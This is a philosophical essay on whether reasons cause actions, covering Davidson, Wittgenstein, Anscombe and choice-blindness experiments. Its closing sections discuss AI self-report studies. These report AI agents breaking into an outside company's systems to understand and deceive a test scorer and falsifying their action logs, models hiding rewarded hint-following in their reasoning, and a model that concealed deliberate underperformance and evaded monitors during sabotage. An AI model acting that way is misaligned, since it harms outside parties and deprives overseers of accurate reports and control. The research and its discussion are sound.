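George Wilson and Scott Sehon answer the challenge by appealing to purposes. On their view, saying that Larry went *in order to* get a haircut explains why he went, and the explanation is not implicitly causal. They hold that purpose is a basic feature of what people do and can't be reduced to causes.

Defenders of this view can tell which purpose a person had by asking what she would have done if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Guido Löhrer and Sehon in which Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had not been healthy, so she ate it for her health. Defenders of the view say that such facts about what she would have done rest on the purposive structure of her action, not on causal relations between her mental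 states and her movements.

The test usually works, but it can fail when someone has a second reason that would have led them to act without the first. Megan Fritts, who defends a similar test, describes someone who goes to an egg stand because she has a crush on the farmer. If she had known the farmer would be away, she might have gone anyway to buy eggs for omelettes. Fritts replies that if the omelettes are not actually motivating her, more than the farmer's absence would have to change before they did, so we should not count that case. Capraru changes the example to block this reply. A man goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados and hasn't thought about the fact that he is running out of yogurt. If the discount had been cancelled, he would have consulted his usual checklist, noticed the yogurt, and gone anyway. He went for the avocados, even though he would have gone without them.

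This example doesn't easily settle the question in the causal theorist's favor. One well-known theory says that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, and it has the same trouble with backup causes. If two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the second would have broken it anyway. But we can still say that the first stone hit the bottle and the second didn't. The causal theorist hopes to find a similar process in Larry that led from one desire to his going. Wilson and Sehon can say only that one purpose was his and the other wasn't.

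They may be content with that, since every theory takes something as basic. But purposes then look strangely separate from everything else that explains how bodies move. Wilson accepts as a fundamental fact about agency that someone with no objective in view won't even try to act. Capraru objects that people's rationality often has an explanation. Suppose a man who has slept badly eats a whole meringue pie he meant to share with his guests. The next day, after sleeping well, he eats sensibly. We explain his recovery by his sleep rather than treating it as a fundamental fact.

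Sehon gives a better argument for keeping purposes apart from causes. Every purposive action has some causal story, but physical science would find nothing in common between the stories of a man buying soda, a woman eating asparagus and a child hiding under a bed. Capraru replies that biologists can explain adaptation by natural selection even though physicists have no general description of it, and that cognitive scientists may one day find what these stories have in common, though they have not found it yet. Still, Sehon's point shows at most that we can't translate talk of purposes into physics, which Davidson also believes.

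### What Larry says and does at the barber's

A follower of Wittgenstein can refuse to look for one relation that links every action to its reason. Larry looked in the mirror, complained about his hair and said he was going to have it cut. He sat down in the barber's chair at Gus's. When Gus said he had run out of cream soda, Larry stayed, and he now sincerely says that he went for the haircut. We go by facts like these when we say why people do things. If someone asks what *makes* it true that Larry went for the haircut, we can only point to more facts like these.

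Browne defends an approach of this kind. He describes a friend who comes to a crossroads and follows a sign pointing left. A stranger who has never seen a signpost looks at the tapered plank of wood and also decides to go left. Only the friend follows the sign. Nothing special need have happened in her as she turned, and she may not have thought about the sign at all. She counts as following it because she can use signs and belongs to a practice of using them. We can explain what acting for a reason is by describing cases like hers, without a general theory.

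The example explains well what makes something a case of following a sign. But Larry knows how to use barbers' shops for both haircuts and soda, and his training and customs are the same whichever he goes for. So the surroundings would have to include something that distinguishes the two desires. Davidson objected that talk of patterns and contexts doesn't explain how a reason is connected to an action, since the pattern contains both. He added that a cause and its effect also form a pattern, which explains the effect in a way we already understand.

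Larry can say which desire he acted on, and in ordinary life his word often settles the matter. But people are sometimes wrong about which of two motives moved them. Larry's sincere answer could be wrong too, so something besides his word makes it right when it is right. A Wittgensteinian will say that his other behaviour can correct him. For example, we would doubt him if he had left as soon as he heard that there was no soda. This is a reasonable description of how we decide, but it resembles the way we look for causes, by checking what happens when one candidate is absent.

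Capraru attributes a more systematic version of the appeal to surroundings to Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro. As he reads them, the reason that explains an action is the one that makes the most sense of it. He objects that this would make people out to be far more rational than they are. A man who puts off his tax return to watch television has better reasons for doing the return. Tanney and D'Oro could answer that watching television makes perfect sense given how lazy he is, but then "making sense" includes facts about what tends to move this particular man.

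Larry's case raises a harder problem for this view, because the haircut and the soda might make equally good sense of his trip. Someone could accept that there is then no fact about which was his reason, and that may be right for a man who wanted both and got both without thinking about it. But it seems wrong to say that Larry had no particular reason merely because nobody could work out what it was. He can have a secret motive, whereas Sherlock Holmes, as Capraru points out, can't have one that none of the stories mentions, because there is nothing more to Holmes than the stories.

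### Why reasons predict actions

Despite these objections, Capraru thinks that opponents have met Davidson's challenge, and that Ginet did so rather easily. He therefore proposes a different argument. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons much better than chance. We would expect this if reasons tend to cause actions, but it would look like an enormous coincidence if they didn't.

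One could try to explain the fit between our reasons and our movements without saying that reasons cause anything. Perhaps, as Leibniz thought, God set the two series of events going at the beginning so that they would always agree. Or perhaps something in the brain causes Larry's desire and then separately causes him to walk to Gus's. The first explanation is extravagant, and the second is possible, but nobody has given us grounds to believe it.

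Some of the fit between people's desires and their behaviour is less surprising than Capraru makes it sound. We decide what people want partly by looking at what they do, so we would hardly ascribe to someone desires that never agreed with his behaviour. Davidson himself insisted on this. But it doesn't explain all our predictions. If Larry tells his wife on Monday that he wants a haircut and intends to go to Gus's on Tuesday, she can count on finding him there, and she didn't learn what he wanted by watching him on Tuesday. By far the simplest explanation is that his wish helps bring him there.

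The argument gives good support to the claim that reasons are usually among the causes of actions, but less direct support to Davidson's answer about Larry. Someone could agree that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and still say that it was his *reason* because of his accompanying intention or purpose. Capraru replies that this other relation would then have to be present whenever a reason causes an action, and that we would need to explain this second coincidence. He is probably right to ask for an explanation, though an opponent could say that the intention and the effect go together because having an intention normally moves us to act.

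### Hurricanes on page 5

If reasons are causes, we might expect laws to connect them with actions. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that there are none. When we say that a rock broke a window, we imply, on Hume's view, that similar things happen in similar circumstances. When we say that a man handed over his money because someone threatened him, we don't imply that he would do so again. Murray (1995) notes in *Is Davidson's Theory of Action Consistent?* that this was once a common objection to the causal theory.

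Davidson thought it would be a mistake to answer that we know some rough laws about threats and that psychologists will improve them. What we later call *the* reason for an action was often only one of many considerations the person had when she acted. To predict her action, we would need a law for weighing all her desires and beliefs against one another, and we can't get one by refining a generalization about what people do when threatened.

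Davidson answered that Hume's claim about laws is ambiguous. It could mean that "the rock broke the window" implies a law about rocks and windows, or that some law covers what happened, perhaps in different terms. We can be sure that the rock broke the window without knowing any law that specifies exactly which blows break which windows.

Davidson imagines that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 of one newspaper with events on page 13 of another. He thinks looking for a law connecting hurricanes with catastrophes is only slightly less ridiculous. A precise law would concern something like pressures and masses. In the same way, if Larry's wish for a haircut caused him to go to Gus's, a law may cover the two events, but it needn't contain the words "wish"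 or "haircut".

### From three principles to anomalous monism

In "Mental Events" (1970) Davidson turned this defence into a theory of mind. He starts from three principles that seem to conflict:

- At least some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to sink it.
- Where one event causes another, some strict law covers them. Davidson treats this as an assumption and doesn't argue for it in the essay.
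- No strict laws let us predict or explain mental events.

The third principle needs the most defence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, it rules out both laws that connect the mental with the physical and strict laws that connect mental events with one another. Davidson illustrates the second point with the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides it. Physicists can say how fast a body falls in a vacuum and check beforehand whether there is one, but we can't check in the same way that no other desire will override the man's wish. Often we find out what he wanted most by seeing what he does.

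Davidson connects this with how we ascribe beliefs and desires. Suppose we try to define a man's belief that there is life on Mars in purely behavioural terms, as his saying "Yes" when he hears "Is there life on Mars?" His answer shows what he believes only if he understands English and means to answer the question. Each time we repair the definition, we have to mention something else about his mind. We can therefore ascribe a belief only along with many others, and we try to interpret the person as reasonably consistent. If he says he wants an omelette and then pushes it away, we look for another belief or desire that would make sense of this. Physicists do not use this standard of reasonableness when they explain why a stone is in an unexpected place.

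So a strict law connecting brain states with beliefs would force us to ascribe beliefs on physical grounds alone, whether or not they made sense together. Davidson thinks we would then no longer be talking about beliefs, though he admits that his argument for this is not a proof. He accepts that a certain brain state might happen always to accompany a certain belief, but denies that we would have reason to trust this as a law. The generalization might be like the one in an example the encyclopedia adapts from Jaegwon Kim. All the red things in a room are edible because they are tomatoes and cherries, but this gives us no reason to think that a green book would be edible if it were red.

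The three principles together lead to the surprising conclusion that a mental event that causes a physical one is itself physical. Suppose Larry notices his shaggy hair in the mirror and this causes his legs to move. By the second principle, some strict law covers the noticing and the movement. By the third, this law can't describe the first event as a noticing. Davidson thinks the law must describe it in physical terms instead, because only physics offers a theory complete enough to have strict laws. The noticing therefore has a physical description, and any event with a physical description is a physical event.

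Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event that interacts with physical events is itself physical, and it is anomalous because no strict laws connect the mental and physical descriptions of these events. The view concerns particular events, such as Larry's noticing his hair on Tuesday morning, and doesn't imply that the same kind of thing happens in everyone's brain when they notice their hair. Davidson argued that mental events are physical partly from the absence of laws correlating the two, whereas philosophers had usually thought that we could identify them only if we found such laws.

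The argument is valid if we grant that all strict laws are physical, but it depends heavily on the second principle. Someone who thinks that one thing can cause another without any strict law can agree with Davidson about Larry and the haircut but reject his monism.

### Whether wanting does any work

Suppose a birthday present falls off a shelf and breaks a vase. The vase broke because the present was heavy, and its being a present made no difference. Davidson's critics say his view makes mental properties equally irrelevant to what events cause. On his view, they say, Larry's noticing his hair caused him to go out because of its physical properties, and its being a noticing made no difference. *Anomalous Monism and the Causal Efficacy of the Mental* (1993), which defends Davidson, describes the charge as the claim that only the physical properties of things retain true causal power.

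Kim made this objection in "The Myth of Nonreductive Materialism" (1989), part of what Murray calls a "small industry of criticism". He argued that if events are causes only because they fall under physical laws, their mental properties make no difference to what they cause. We could imagine removing all the mental properties without changing any cause or effect. If so, Davidson has shown that Larry's reason is a cause, but not that it causes anything by being that reason.

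Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that the objection misunderstands causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that he distinguished causing something from explaining it. In his view, one event causes another however we describe them, but the descriptions matter when we explain. He saw no sense in adding that an event causes another "as mental" or "as physical". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack wakes Jill by stomping about. If we say only that his walking woke her, we may be referring to the same event, but we haven't explained why she woke.

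This reply alone won't satisfy the owner of the vase, who can point out that the present's weight mattered and its being a present didn't. Davidson's second reply relies on supervenience, the principle that two events can't differ in their mental properties unless they also differ physically. If Larry had not noticed his hair, something physical would also have been different, and he might not have gone out. So it does make a difference whether he noticed it. Whether the parcel was a present made no difference, because an identical parcel that nobody meant as a gift would also have broken the vase.

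The second reply seems to give us most of what we want when we say that a wish made a difference, but it is unclear how strong a dependence it relies on. In *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, McLaughlin (2015) examines a dilemma often credited to Kim. If supervenience holds only weakly, no two events in our own world are physically alike but mentally different. That isn't enough to establish how Larry's mind depends on his body, or what would have happened if he had been different. If supervenience holds strongly, physically identical events must be mentally identical in every possible case, which looks like the kind of law connecting the physical and the mental that Davidson denied. McLaughlin thinks this dilemma is false, but he finds a related one that nobody has resolved.

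Davidson's answer about the haircut doesn't depend on how this debate ends, since we can say which of Larry's two desires he acted on if we know which one caused him to go. The objection matters more for Davidson's claim that a reason explains an action both by causing it and by showing what the person saw in it. If what Larry wanted had no bearing on what his wanting caused, it would be a coincidence that the desire that caused him to go also showed what he saw in going. Saying that he went "because" of that desire would obscure the coincidence.

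### What "because" reports

Davidson accepts much of what Wittgenstein's followers said. He agrees that a reason shows there was something to be said for an action from the agent's point of view. He also agrees that when we learn that someone meant his move as a knight's gambit, or his payment as settling a debt, we understand it by seeing its place among rules and practices. And he denies that psychology could ever be a strict science like physics. On Browne's reading, a Wittgensteinian can concede in return that "she turned left because the sign pointed that way" may report a cause.

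They still disagree about what "because" means in such explanations. Capraru separates three claims that Davidson ran together. The first is that reasons cause actions. The second is that what makes a reason the one we acted on is that it caused the action. The third and strongest is that when we explain an action by a reason, we are already saying that the reason caused it. Capraru defends the first two but doesn't know whether the third is true. Perhaps people mean only that the reason makes sense of the action and somehow accounts for its happening, and it takes further thought to conclude that it does so by causing it.

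Suppose Larry walks to Gus's barbershop every Tuesday out of habit. One Tuesday he also wants a haircut, gets one, and sincerely says that this was why he went. But his wish had no influence on his setting off or on his walk. On Davidson's view, wanting a haircut was not why he went. A Wittgensteinian might say that Larry's statement and what he did at the barbershop are enough to make it the reason. Yet we already cast doubt on such explanations by saying "You'd have gone anyway, you always do," and Larry might well agree once someone reminds him that it is Tuesday.

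## How agents know and state their own reasons

If a neighbour asks Larry where he is going, Larry can say "To Gus's, for a haircut" without observing his own behaviour. The neighbour would have to follow him or know his habits to say the same. Philosophers call this advantage *first-person authority*. We normally accept what people say about their own thoughts, aims and actions unless we have a particular reason to doubt it. But Larry's stated reason seems less secure than his stated destination. He could hardly be wrong that he is walking to the barber's, whereas his Tuesday habit already makes us wonder whether he left the house to get a haircut.

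### Answering without looking

Wittgenstein rejects the idea that Larry observes an intention in his mind and reports it, much as the neighbour might report seeing him pass. As in the case of the brief plan to deceive, his reason is that an image of the barber's chair, or a feeling of resolve, could be there without the intention.

In later remarks that McGinn quotes, Wittgenstein writes that "my relation to my actions is not one of observation". When Larry says he is going to Gus's, he predicts, without watching himself, what his wife could predict from watching him. Wittgenstein grants that people sometimes observe their own behaviour. A man learning to dance may study his feet in a mirror, but he doesn't need the mirror to know that he is practising a waltz.

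Wittgenstein treats reasons similarly. In §490 of the *Investigations* he asks how I know that a certain train of thought has led me to an action, and he again uses the comparison with a calculation, this time one that leads to a further experiment. Suppose a chemist calculates that her solution is too weak and adds more salt. If someone asks why she added it, she goes through the calculation again, without looking for a link between the calculation and the movement of her hand.

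This explains why nobody asks the chemist for evidence, but not why she is usually right. Part of the answer is that we would stop treating people's announcements as expressions of intention if they rarely came true, as we would with someone who keeps announcing that he is leaving but never goes. But Wittgenstein didn't try to explain how people manage to get their announcements right.

### The shopping list and the detective

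Anscombe gave a more definite account of what such a person knows. In *Intention* she imagines a man shopping with a list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If both say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by crossing out "butter" on his list.

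Anscombe thinks a person's knowledge of his own intentional action is like a shopper's list, unlike the knowledge a detective gets by watching the shopper. She calls the agent's knowledge *practical knowledge* and, borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, describes it as "the cause of what it understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she means a formal cause, so the agent's understanding of what he is doing makes his action the kind of action it is. In her example, the man pumping water is refilling the house's supply intentionally only because that is what he takes himself to be doing. Scholars disagree about whether she also thought practical knowledge produces the movement, as Davidson's causes do.

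She had the central idea by the spring of 1954, when she wrote to von Wright that "I know what I do as I know what I say", and that this knowledge does not come from the facts. For example, Larry knows what he is telling the neighbour without having to listen to himself.

Anscombe extends this knowledge beyond the agent's own body. A man painting a wall yellow can know without observation that he is painting it yellow, while other people know it by looking. He still needs his eyes to guide the brush. If the light is poor and the tin contains white paint, he is wrong about what he is doing. Anscombe accepts that people can make such mistakes about what they are more immediately doing, but insists that these mistakes must be rare, even though people often fail to achieve what they finally want.

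The shopping list shows where any mistake lies but not whether there is one, and being right by luck isn't knowledge. Someone who clears a wide ditch partly because he was optimistic about it didn't know beforehand that he would get across. Sarah Paul suggests that we infer what we are doing from our intentions, which we know, and from the fact that we usually carry them out. We make the inference too quickly to notice it. Her account explains why people are mostly right, but critics complain that it has us work out our own actions from evidence, as a detective would. Other philosophers think that skill separates knowledge from luck, since a practised jumper's confidence is no accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nothing close to a consensus.

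Anscombe gives people less authority over *why* they act. Her man at the pump says he was only doing his job, and she asks whether he can settle his intentions by saying what they are. She replies that at some point only what he says is a sign of his intention, though others may still doubt his sincerity. But he can't disown the means to his ends. If someone is paying him to poison the household, and he pumps the water to earn the money, he can't say that he never intended to poison anyone.

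### Ten carbon copies

Anscombe and some of her followers hold that anyone who does something intentionally knows that he is doing it. One argument for this relies on a reply that, as we saw, defeats her question "Why?". A man who says "I didn't realize I was humming" wasn't humming intentionally. But people usually say this when they had no idea at all, so the example shows at most that an agent must be partly aware of what he does intentionally. The question also informs him that he is humming, so he may know it afterwards only because someone asked.

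A better argument starts from the claim that a person who is doing something intentionally seems able to properly assert that he is doing it. Many philosophers think that nobody can properly assert what he doesn't know. If both claims are true, he knows what he is doing.

Davidson's carbon copier, who intends to make ten legible copies but doubts that he is succeeding, is a counterexample to both the conclusion and the first premise. Davidson says that if the tenth copy is coming out legibly, the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally. But the man couldn't properly assert that he is making them; at most he could say that he is trying to.

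For a long time most philosophers thought this settled the matter. More recent defenders of Anscombe, influenced by Michael Thompson, reply that a person can be doing something without ever finishing it. A woman can be crossing the street when a shout makes her turn back. In the same way, a man who can check his copies and make more if some are faint may know that he is making ten, even if he doesn't know that this attempt will succeed. If he has only one attempt, as in a copying competition, he may not know that he is making ten. But then, they say, if he did make ten legible copies, it would be too much of an accident to count as intentional.

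The first half of this reply is convincing, but the second is much less so. A footballer who scores three penalties in four doesn't know that the next one will go in, but when it does, he has scored intentionally, so a success can be uncertain without being accidental. John Schwenkler gives an example without even the appearance of luck. A man is pumping water into one of many cisterns and knows that several of them are broken, but not which. His happens to be sound. He has full control of what he is doing, and we can ask him why he is filling the cistern, yet the most he can say is that he *thinks* he is filling it.

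In "Agency," Davidson replaced Anscombe's requirement with a weaker one, that a person who acts must know what he is doing under at least one description under which the action is intentional. The copier may not know that he is making ten copies, but he knows that he is writing, or that he is pressing on the paper. The weaker requirement fits both the copier and the man at the cistern. It also keeps part of Anscombe's insight, since someone who had no idea what he was doing under any description would hardly be acting. But it gives up her more interesting claim, that we can know what our actions bring about, such as the marks on the sheets below, as directly as we know what we mean to do.

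### How Larry could know a cause

If the haircut is Larry's reason for going only because his wanting it caused him to go, then he claims to know a cause when he states his reason. This looks odd because he has run no experiments on himself, as the *Blue Book*'s contrast between reasons and causes suggests.

Davidson agrees that we usually know our own reasons without evidence or observation, but he thinks we can be wrong about them, especially when we have two reasons for the same action. For example, you may want to save Charles pain and also want him out of the way, and be mistaken about which of these moved you. Like Browne, Davidson doesn't accept that we can know causes only by induction from repeated cases. He thinks a single case is sometimes enough to persuade us that one thing caused another.

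Speaks objects that this removes an argument against Davidson but doesn't explain how such knowledge is possible. Larry may not need induction to know a cause, but he must know it somehow.

In "First Person Authority" (1984) Davidson partly explained why speakers normally know their own beliefs better than their listeners do. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and he and his listener both know that he holds this sentence true. The listener still has to work out what he means by it. Davidson doesn't, because the meaning of his words depends on how he regularly uses them, so he can misuse a word now and then but can't be wrong in general about what his words mean. He therefore normally knows what he believes just by knowing which sentence he holds true, while his listener may misinterpret him.

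This explanation doesn't require people to observe their own minds, and in that respect Davidson is close to Wittgenstein. It accounts fairly well for how Larry knows he wants a haircut, but not for how he knows that he went out because of this want rather than out of habit or a thirst for cream soda. So Davidson gives us good reason to trust people about what they want and believe, but much less reason to trust them about which of their wants they acted on.

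### The wrong photograph

Normally nobody can check a person's account of her private reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, did so with a conjuring trick. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why the participant had chosen it. But in three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph.

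Participants noticed the switch immediately in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Even counting those who later claimed to have suspected something, participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wore none. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

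Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. The researchers also compared what people said about real and switched choices, and found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the explanations were.

The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a follow-up in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then sampled their favourite again while explaining the choice. The researchers had switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Other researchers have since applied the method to investments and pensions. *Choice blindness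 in financial decision making* reports that many participants miss the switch even when experimenters take account of attention, engagement and social effects.

The man with the earrings can't have chosen for the reason he gave, but that doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are equally false. In the ordinary trials, a participant holds the photograph she really chose, so when she says what she likes about it, she may well mention what attracted her in the first place. The similarity between the two sets of explanations suggests that people arrive at them in the same way, which may be fairly reliable when nobody switches the cards. People are also more likely to forget which of two strangers they preferred than why they left a marriage.

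On Davidson's account, the man has made a false statement about a cause. He was wrong about which features moved him, as you might be wrong about Charles. Davidson can easily accept this, although he might have been surprised by how often people make this mistake and how little the participants hesitated.

Wittgenstein's account fits one half of the result very well. If giving a reason doesn't mean reading a record of what went on inside, we should expect people to be able to give reasons without one. The *Blue Book* allows for a painter who produces his justification only afterwards. The other half is a further difficulty for McGinn's claim that truthful statements of this kind are also true, since the man with the earrings was truthful but what he said was false. A Wittgensteinian can at least reply that we correct him by the photograph he pointed to, which everyone could have seen.

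Anscombe's claim holds up best, because the participants knew what they were doing while they did it. When the man pointed at a face, he knew that he was choosing it. He went wrong a few seconds later, when he explained his choice by looking at the photograph in his hand, much as Anscombe's detective records what a shopper buys by looking at what is in the basket.

### How a model describes its own addition

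Researchers can examine a language model's inner workings far more closely than a person's, and they can change those workings and run the same conversation again. Such studies test whether what a model writes about its own processing is correct, regardless of whether we decide it has reasons.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how one of the company's Claude models adds two numbers. To add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

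The researchers think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. The text it learned from is full of people explaining the schoolbook method and contains nothing about the two paths. Similarly, people can catch a ball and give a completely wrong account of how they judged where it would land. The result is weaker evidence about reasons than it first seems, because we expect a person to know why he wanted the total, not how his brain adds. The researchers also judged that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

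A second Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), bears more directly on reasons. It tested whether the long passage of reasoning that some models write before they answer, often called a *chain of thought*, mentions what actually led to the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both.

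Comparing the models' answers with and without the hint serves the same purpose as asking whether Mary would have eaten the asparagus if it had been unhealthy. It gives good grounds for saying that the hint made the difference. Not mentioning the hint is not quite the same as giving a false reason, and a student who had overheard the answer might not mention it in an essay either. But the passages that omitted the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not simply being brief. When the researchers trained models on questions where following a wrong hint earned a reward, the models learned to follow it almost every time, but in most test settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

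Chen and colleagues' results give us a reason not to rely on the office assistant's message alone when judging whether the organiser's illness or the double booking led it to cancel the meeting.

### An inserted word

A third Anthropic study found a case in which a model's report about itself does depend on its inner states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey asked Claude models for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting. He then edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have answered with an unrelated word, "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident.

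Lindsey then repeated the test, but planted the pattern of internal activity that goes with the idea of bread at a point before the inserted answer. The model now tended to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a story about why it had thought of bread. Planting an unrelated idea did not have the same effect. The text was the same in both versions, so the model was not judging only by whether "bread" suited the conversation. It seems to have compared the answer with some trace of its earlier processing.

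Unlike Johansson's participants, whose choice blindness usually led them to accept the wrong photograph, the model usually rejected the wrong word until someone altered its internal state to match. But this ability is narrow and unreliable. When the model accepted "bread", the reason it gave was as false as the man's remark about earrings. In a related test, Lindsey planted an idea and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the idea only about one time in five.

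Davidson would find the experiment interesting because it connects a model's statement about itself with a cause, but it doesn't show that the planted pattern was an intention. Wittgenstein's question about a tickle that accompanied every intention also applies to a pattern that makes a model write "I meant to say that".

### Reading a motive from written reasoning

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents taking a computer-security test for OpenAI broke into the systems of an outside company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They thought the agents might plausibly have wanted either to steal answers to the test or to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. They judged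 that the second was the main motive.

Both aims would make sense of the same break-in, as the haircut and the soda both made sense of Larry's walk. The investigators relied mainly on what the agents had written, in about 1,300 records that included their reasoning and in more than 70,000 messages and files they had shared with one another. Their table of motives for 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour lists 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Because an agent could have several motives, these figures barely distinguish the two aims. A further classification listed the scorer as the *main* motive for roughly 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent.

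The agents' situation supports the same conclusion. Many of them were already confident that their task was impossible, and an agent that believes this has little use for a stolen solution. There is also some reason to think they weren't writing their reasoning for show. Some tried to falsify the record of their actions because they thought the scorer would read it, but they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning.

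Still, the figures are less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents sort the motives and did not have time to check the results carefully. The sorting agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Many of the attackers also had no clear idea of how the break-in would help them and just hoped to find something useful. The investigators' wording, that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, is about as strong a claim as this evidence supports.

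It may become harder to learn an AI model's reasons from what it writes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it hid that it was deliberately doing badly, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. But if Astra wrote that it wanted to know how a test was scored and didn't mention wanting the answers, an investigator could still give some weight to the statement but would have to give less to the omission.

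## What Davidson's account implies for artificial systems

The investigators of the July break-in asked which of two aims had led the agents to act. A follower of Davidson would first ask whether the agents had aims at all. On his account, an artificial system does not act intentionally if it lacks beliefs and pro attitudes, or if it has them but they did not cause its output in the right way.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" Davidson could take beliefs and desires for granted because he was writing about people. In later essays he set demanding conditions for having them.

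### Apples and diseases

Watching a man take an apple from a box doesn't tell us much about what he believes. He may think he is taking the best apple or the largest one, and these are different beliefs even if the largest apple is the best. In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson argues that we can't generally tell such beliefs apart without understanding what the man says. But we can't understand what he says without knowing much of what he believes, because whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes about the world.

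Davidson calls his solution *interpretation*. The interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. She starts by assuming the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by her own standards, and pairs his sentences with sentences she would hold true in the same circumstances. Later she can allow for mistakes, but only against a background of agreement. In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, Davidson points out that a man who has any belief about a disease, even a false one, must have some true beliefs about what diseases are. Otherwise there would be no reason to suppose he was thinking about a disease. If two of a speaker's sincere assertions flatly contradict each other, the interpreter should suspect she has misunderstood him.

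It follows that nobody has just one belief. To credit the office assistant with believing that the room is double-booked, we would also have to credit it with beliefs about rooms, meetings and times of day. A calendar program that stores the word "conflict" next to an entry has no belief about a conflict, because nothing else in the program would justify that description. A language model meets this requirement much better, since it can answer many questions about rooms and meetings.

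### Why thought needs talk

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson claims that a creature has thoughts only if it can interpret the speech of another. "Rational Animals" (1982) gives the argument in two steps. Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty. She is surprised because she realises her belief was false, so she must understand that beliefs can be true or false. Davidson thinks that having any belief requires this understanding. He then argues that a creature gets the idea of a truth independent of what it thinks by communicating with others about a world they share. He admits that he cannot prove this is the only way to get it.

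The second step relies on what Davidson called triangulation. When a small child says "dog", the dog is one cause of her saying it, but so are the light reaching her eyes and the activity in her brain, so something has to settle which of these her word is about. Her father also responds to the dog, and he responds to her saying "dog" by agreeing or correcting her. Of all the causes acting on them, the dog is the one they share. Davidson thinks that without a second creature nothing would settle what the child is responding to, and so nothing would make it a mistake for her to call a fox "dog".

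The first step in Davidson's argument, that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, is the weaker one. A toddler who looks for her ball under the wrong cushion seems to believe it is there, though she may be years away from understanding what a belief is. The coin example shows that being surprised at one's own error requires the concept of belief, but it doesn't show that believing does. Even if Davidson is right, his requirement rules out cats and dogs more clearly than it rules out language models, which can at least discuss other people's mistakes.

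### Art and Swampman

Davidson first wrote at length about an artificial agent in "The Material Mind" (1973). He imagines that scientists understand the brain completely and build a man from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Davidson calls him, "or it", Art. Art is physically just like a man, inside and out, and nobody could tell by watching or talking to him that he was made in a laboratory. He says that, "aside from the matter of provenance", Art's claim to be acting voluntarily is as good as any person's.

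Davidson doesn't say outright that Art thinks, and he hedges by writing that Art has answered questions "(as it seems)". The essay is about psychology rather than machines. Art's makers could explain all his movements in physical terms, but Davidson argues that this would teach them much less about psychology than we might expect, because nothing in the physical description identifies a particular state as a belief or an intention. By the same reasoning, a researcher who had traced every computation in a language model would still have to make sense of what the model writes and does before she could call any of its internal patterns a belief.

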